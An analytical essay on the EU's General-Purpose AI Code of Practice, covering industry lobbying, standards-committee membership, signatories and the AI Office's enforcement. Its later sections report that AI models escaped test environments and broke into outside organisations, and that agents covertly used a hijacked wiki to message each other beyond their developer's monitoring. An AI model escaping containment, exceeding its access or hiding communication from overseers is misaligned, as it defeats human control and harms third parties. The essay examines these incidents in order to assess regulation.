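The change on discrimination is the one most clearly linked to lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both companies used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk, and it became one in the third draft.

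This is suggestive, but the chairs could have had a legal reason. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most powerful models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. But the same definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have kept discrimination on the list. The four default risks Gasiola names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation.

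Companies fought hardest over copyright. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, called the copyright chapter "make or break". Google and Microsoft argued that the proposed checks would reverse the burden of proof, and the third draft softened those checks. But the final wording on infringing output looks firmer than the third draft's, because it calls for technical safeguards and not just reasonable efforts. The duty to allow external evaluators also survived industry opposition.

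The companies won some arguments and lost others. Their main advantage was that the Code needed their signatures. One civil society representative told the investigators that without those signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters would give the companies enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati likewise argue that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by the number of large companies that signed, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign.

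The Commission could answer with its own threat to impose common rules, but it was under political pressure not to regulate more strictly. The US Mission to the EU sent it a letter objecting to the Code (Euronews, 2025). Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attribute the Code's delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. A week before the Code's publication, 46 chief executives of European companies also asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

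### Did the public lose out?

A change that companies want is not necessarily bad for the public. Some duties are unworkable, and others may lack a legal basis, as Ebers argued about the third draft. The fairest way to judge a change is against the Act, because Parliament and the member states agreed on it.

By that standard, the energy exemption is the most troubling provision, because the Code appears to require less than the law does. But the complaint to the Ombudsman was about the result, and it does not show that companies asked for the exemption. There is a documented request from two companies for the change on discrimination, but it is debatable whether that change fell short of the Act.

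Companies had privileged access and probably used it to weaken particular provisions, above all those on discrimination and copyright. The evidence does not suggest that they captured the whole Code, because it still contains duties they opposed. Lead members of Parliament reached a similar view of the final version, calling it a compromise that "retains core protections" despite intense lobbying.

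### Who sits on the standards committees?

Companies can send their own experts to help draft the harmonised standards in JTC 21, the committee responsible for them, so they don't have to persuade an independent chair who writes the text. The committee's working groups decide by consensus.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The Commission put the total number of experts above 200, so the count is incomplete.

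In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of the membership. But in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited an internal survey from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, where the public cannot check them.

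Both counts could be roughly right if many consultants described themselves as independent. Without the consultants, companies account for only 38 per cent of the campaigners' sample. How to classify consultants matters because they don't have to disclose publicly who pays them.

Headcounts also miss the advantage of a company with offices in several countries. It can pay the membership fee of each national standards body and have experts in several delegations. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, and then realising they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national body had agreed, but the head of a delegation can influence that position.

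Four organisations have a right to take part on behalf of consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, but they have no vote. EU grants cover much of their costs. The consumer organisation receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, for work on all standards, not only AI. Most experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents.

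These groups do have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness.

Companies have also lost at least one important dispute. According to an expert on the committee, large US firms pushed it to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard mainly covers risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, and the committee wrote a separate European standard for quality management. The dispute took up more than a year, and some participants suspected that companies welcomed the delay.

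The Commission's control over publication in the Official Journal appears to be a real check. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and in February 2025 it reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. But the officials do not know who the experts work for, because the internal platform records only which national body appointed each of them.

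Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman and asked for rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, which disclose their members and exclude people with conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that make AI systems and much of the necessary expertise. That is a fair objection to a ban, but a company can disclose whom its experts work for and still take part. The Commission also argued that the public has no right to see minutes and drafts because these documents are not part of EU law. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court of Justice had not decided this question.

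In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked for more transparency but did not find maladministration. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with a meaningful review of the standards and with working to involve civil society.

Some academics propose a "twin track" that would let the Commission preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). This would bring standard-setting closer to the Code's procedure, in which a company could not gain influence by sending more people to the meeting.

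## Does anyone check that companies keep to the Code?

The AI Office is responsible for checking. Until 2 August 2026 it had to rely on companies' cooperation, but it can now compel them to cooperate. In its first four months with the new powers, it questioned more than 30 companies. By early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

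### Who signed, and what does signing change?

Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025, Euronews reported. Meta refused to sign, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

By September 2026 the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories plus xAI. The list had shrunk, but it still included most of the companies that matter for safety. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all accepted it. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was on the list.

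Meta still has to obey the Act. It can expect more requests for information than a signatory, because the Commission first has to learn what the company does instead of following the Code.

Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. This is a sensible way for companies to find out what the regulator expects, but it also gives them ongoing contact with officials who may later have to fine them.

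### What can the Commission do?

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided whether to give it access to a model. The Commission sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026, according to the news site The Next Web. OpenAI gave access to a new model of its own more readily, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes.

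Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company that hasn't broken any safety rule. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is enough.

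The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers took effect, lets the Commission ask for far more access than an ordinary customer has. Evaluators may get the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also get every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn what they are testing for.

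In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it finishes an investigation. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the evidence must point at first sight to an infringement. Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

The Commission can also end a case by making a company's commitments binding, and can reopen it if the company breaks them. This partly addresses Hoffmann-Riem's worry about such settlements in competition law.

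### What did the first requests ask?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. They went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to an investigation.

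The safety questions covered how providers protect their models against security threats, whether they let independent outsiders test them, and how they monitor them after release. Soares (2026) adds in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission separately approached providers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the requests what the AI Office now expects a provider to have done. It should have:

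- checked whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk,
- written the necessary documentation,
- appointed a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere,
- signed the Code, or complied with its three chapters in another way.

Mätzler's firm represents providers before the AI Office, so he sees this from the companies' side. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

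The last item on his list is the most interesting legally, because a company that stays out of the Code has to satisfy only the Act. If the AI Office expects non-signatories to match the Code's three chapters, the Code is already becoming the standard for companies that rejected it. Martin Ebers predicted something similar when he wrote that the Code would shape how the Commission interprets the Act's duties. One lawyer's reading of a questionnaire is weak evidence that the AI Office has such a policy, but Meta in particular has reason to watch for one.

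Some providers received no request in August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

### The first hard case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That same month, Anthropic said that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September. All three companies had signed the Code's safety chapter, which is meant to prevent such events.

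Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of July. Both handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), relying on reporting by Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

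On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Two days later the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out when the requests became known. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the breaches happened. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. On that reading, a model that nobody outside the company can use is not yet a product. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face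 breach was an internal research model it never released.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that a provider's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks lasts for the model's whole lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run, well before release. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

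The Commission has the better argument about the purpose of the rules. A duty to assess the risk that a model will escape human control is of little use if it begins only once the model is on sale, and a break-in by an unreleased model harms the victim just as much. The companies have a respectable argument from the text, and it matters more when the penalty is a fine. Their case is weaker for models already on the market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, then the company's flagship. But the incidents took place before the Commission could impose fines, which may give both companies a further defence.

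The Code could help the Commission here. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the two companies kept the commitments they signed. These include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. A company that promised this would find it awkward to argue that the regulator has no say over internal testing. But the Commission can only fine breaches of the Act, so a promise that goes further than the Act creates little more than political pressure.

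### How far does supervision rest on the companies' own reports?

The AI Office mostly learns of an incident when the company reports it or somebody outside the company notices it. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for this, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Its reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

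In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission confirmed in September that it knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, but that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

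In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this; neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission would not reveal when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the company reported without undue delay. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned remedies.

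The wiki case also exposed a gap in the Code, whose deadlines apply to cybersecurity breaches and serious harm. The agents had stolen nothing and caused no measurable damage, but models coordinating for weeks without their developer noticing is an obvious warning of worse to come. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI promised in September to publish its own framework for disclosing such behaviour, so a company may set the threshold for disclosure before any public body does.

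The natural time to close this gap would be the Code's next revision. Revisions are expected at least every two years, so the next would come by about July 2027. That is a long time in this field, since models changed enough in the Code's first year to produce incidents that its reporting rules were not designed for.

Even a complete report, submitted on time, covers only what the company's own tests and monitoring have found. The AI Office can demand unpublished material, but documents alone may not show whether the company's tests would detect a more serious danger. To find out, the AI Office or its experts would have to test the models themselves.

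The AI Office has some of its own sources of information. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Its Scientific Panel of outside experts can issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The whistleblower channel may prove the most useful, because employees are often the only people who know about an incident their company would rather not report.

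### Is the AI Office too small and too slow?

Stan reported in July 2026 that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen, replying to a member of the European Parliament, put the AI Office's staff at more than 140, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two figures probably describe the same unit, and either way a few dozen people supervise the most advanced models of some of the richest companies in the world.

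Bertuzzi notes in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that the Commission competes with those same companies for staff. The Commission plans to compensate with outside help from specialised AI safety firms and from the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members it appointed in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In October, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control over AI.

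This extends the AI Office's reach, but most panel members have academic jobs, and the safety firms may depend on AI developers for business. When the Commission appoints an outside evaluator, it must consider the evaluator's contracts with providers over at least the previous twelve months. This requirement is a better safeguard than the one that applied when the Commission hired consultancies with ties to technology companies to help with the Code, but it could also rule out some of the people who know the models best.

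The complaint about speed is harder to answer. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, wrote that information requests are a necessary first step but cannot enforce the Act on their own. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for Parliament, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. The Commission says it has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, and it did use its powers within weeks of getting them.

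Some of the delay is reasonable, because the Commission is testing a new law on a disputed point and a defeat in court might end its authority over unreleased models. But the Commission spent part of the summer on documents that the companies provided voluntarily and that turned out to be inadequate. If OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers spared a formal request in August because of close dialogue, that dialogue delayed the AI Office's most serious case by several weeks.

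Politics may slow enforcement further. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under its digital markets law. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government could treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover will not worry companies much if they expect their government to talk the Commission out of it.

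The AI Office has so few staff that it also has to choose which risks to pursue. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned against devoting all resources to cyberattacks and loss of control, and wants the Commission to check whether providers have properly considered fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* does list threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers must address. But the Code's default risks do not include large-scale discrimination, so an AI Office that mainly checks whether signatories keep their commitments is less likely to look for it.
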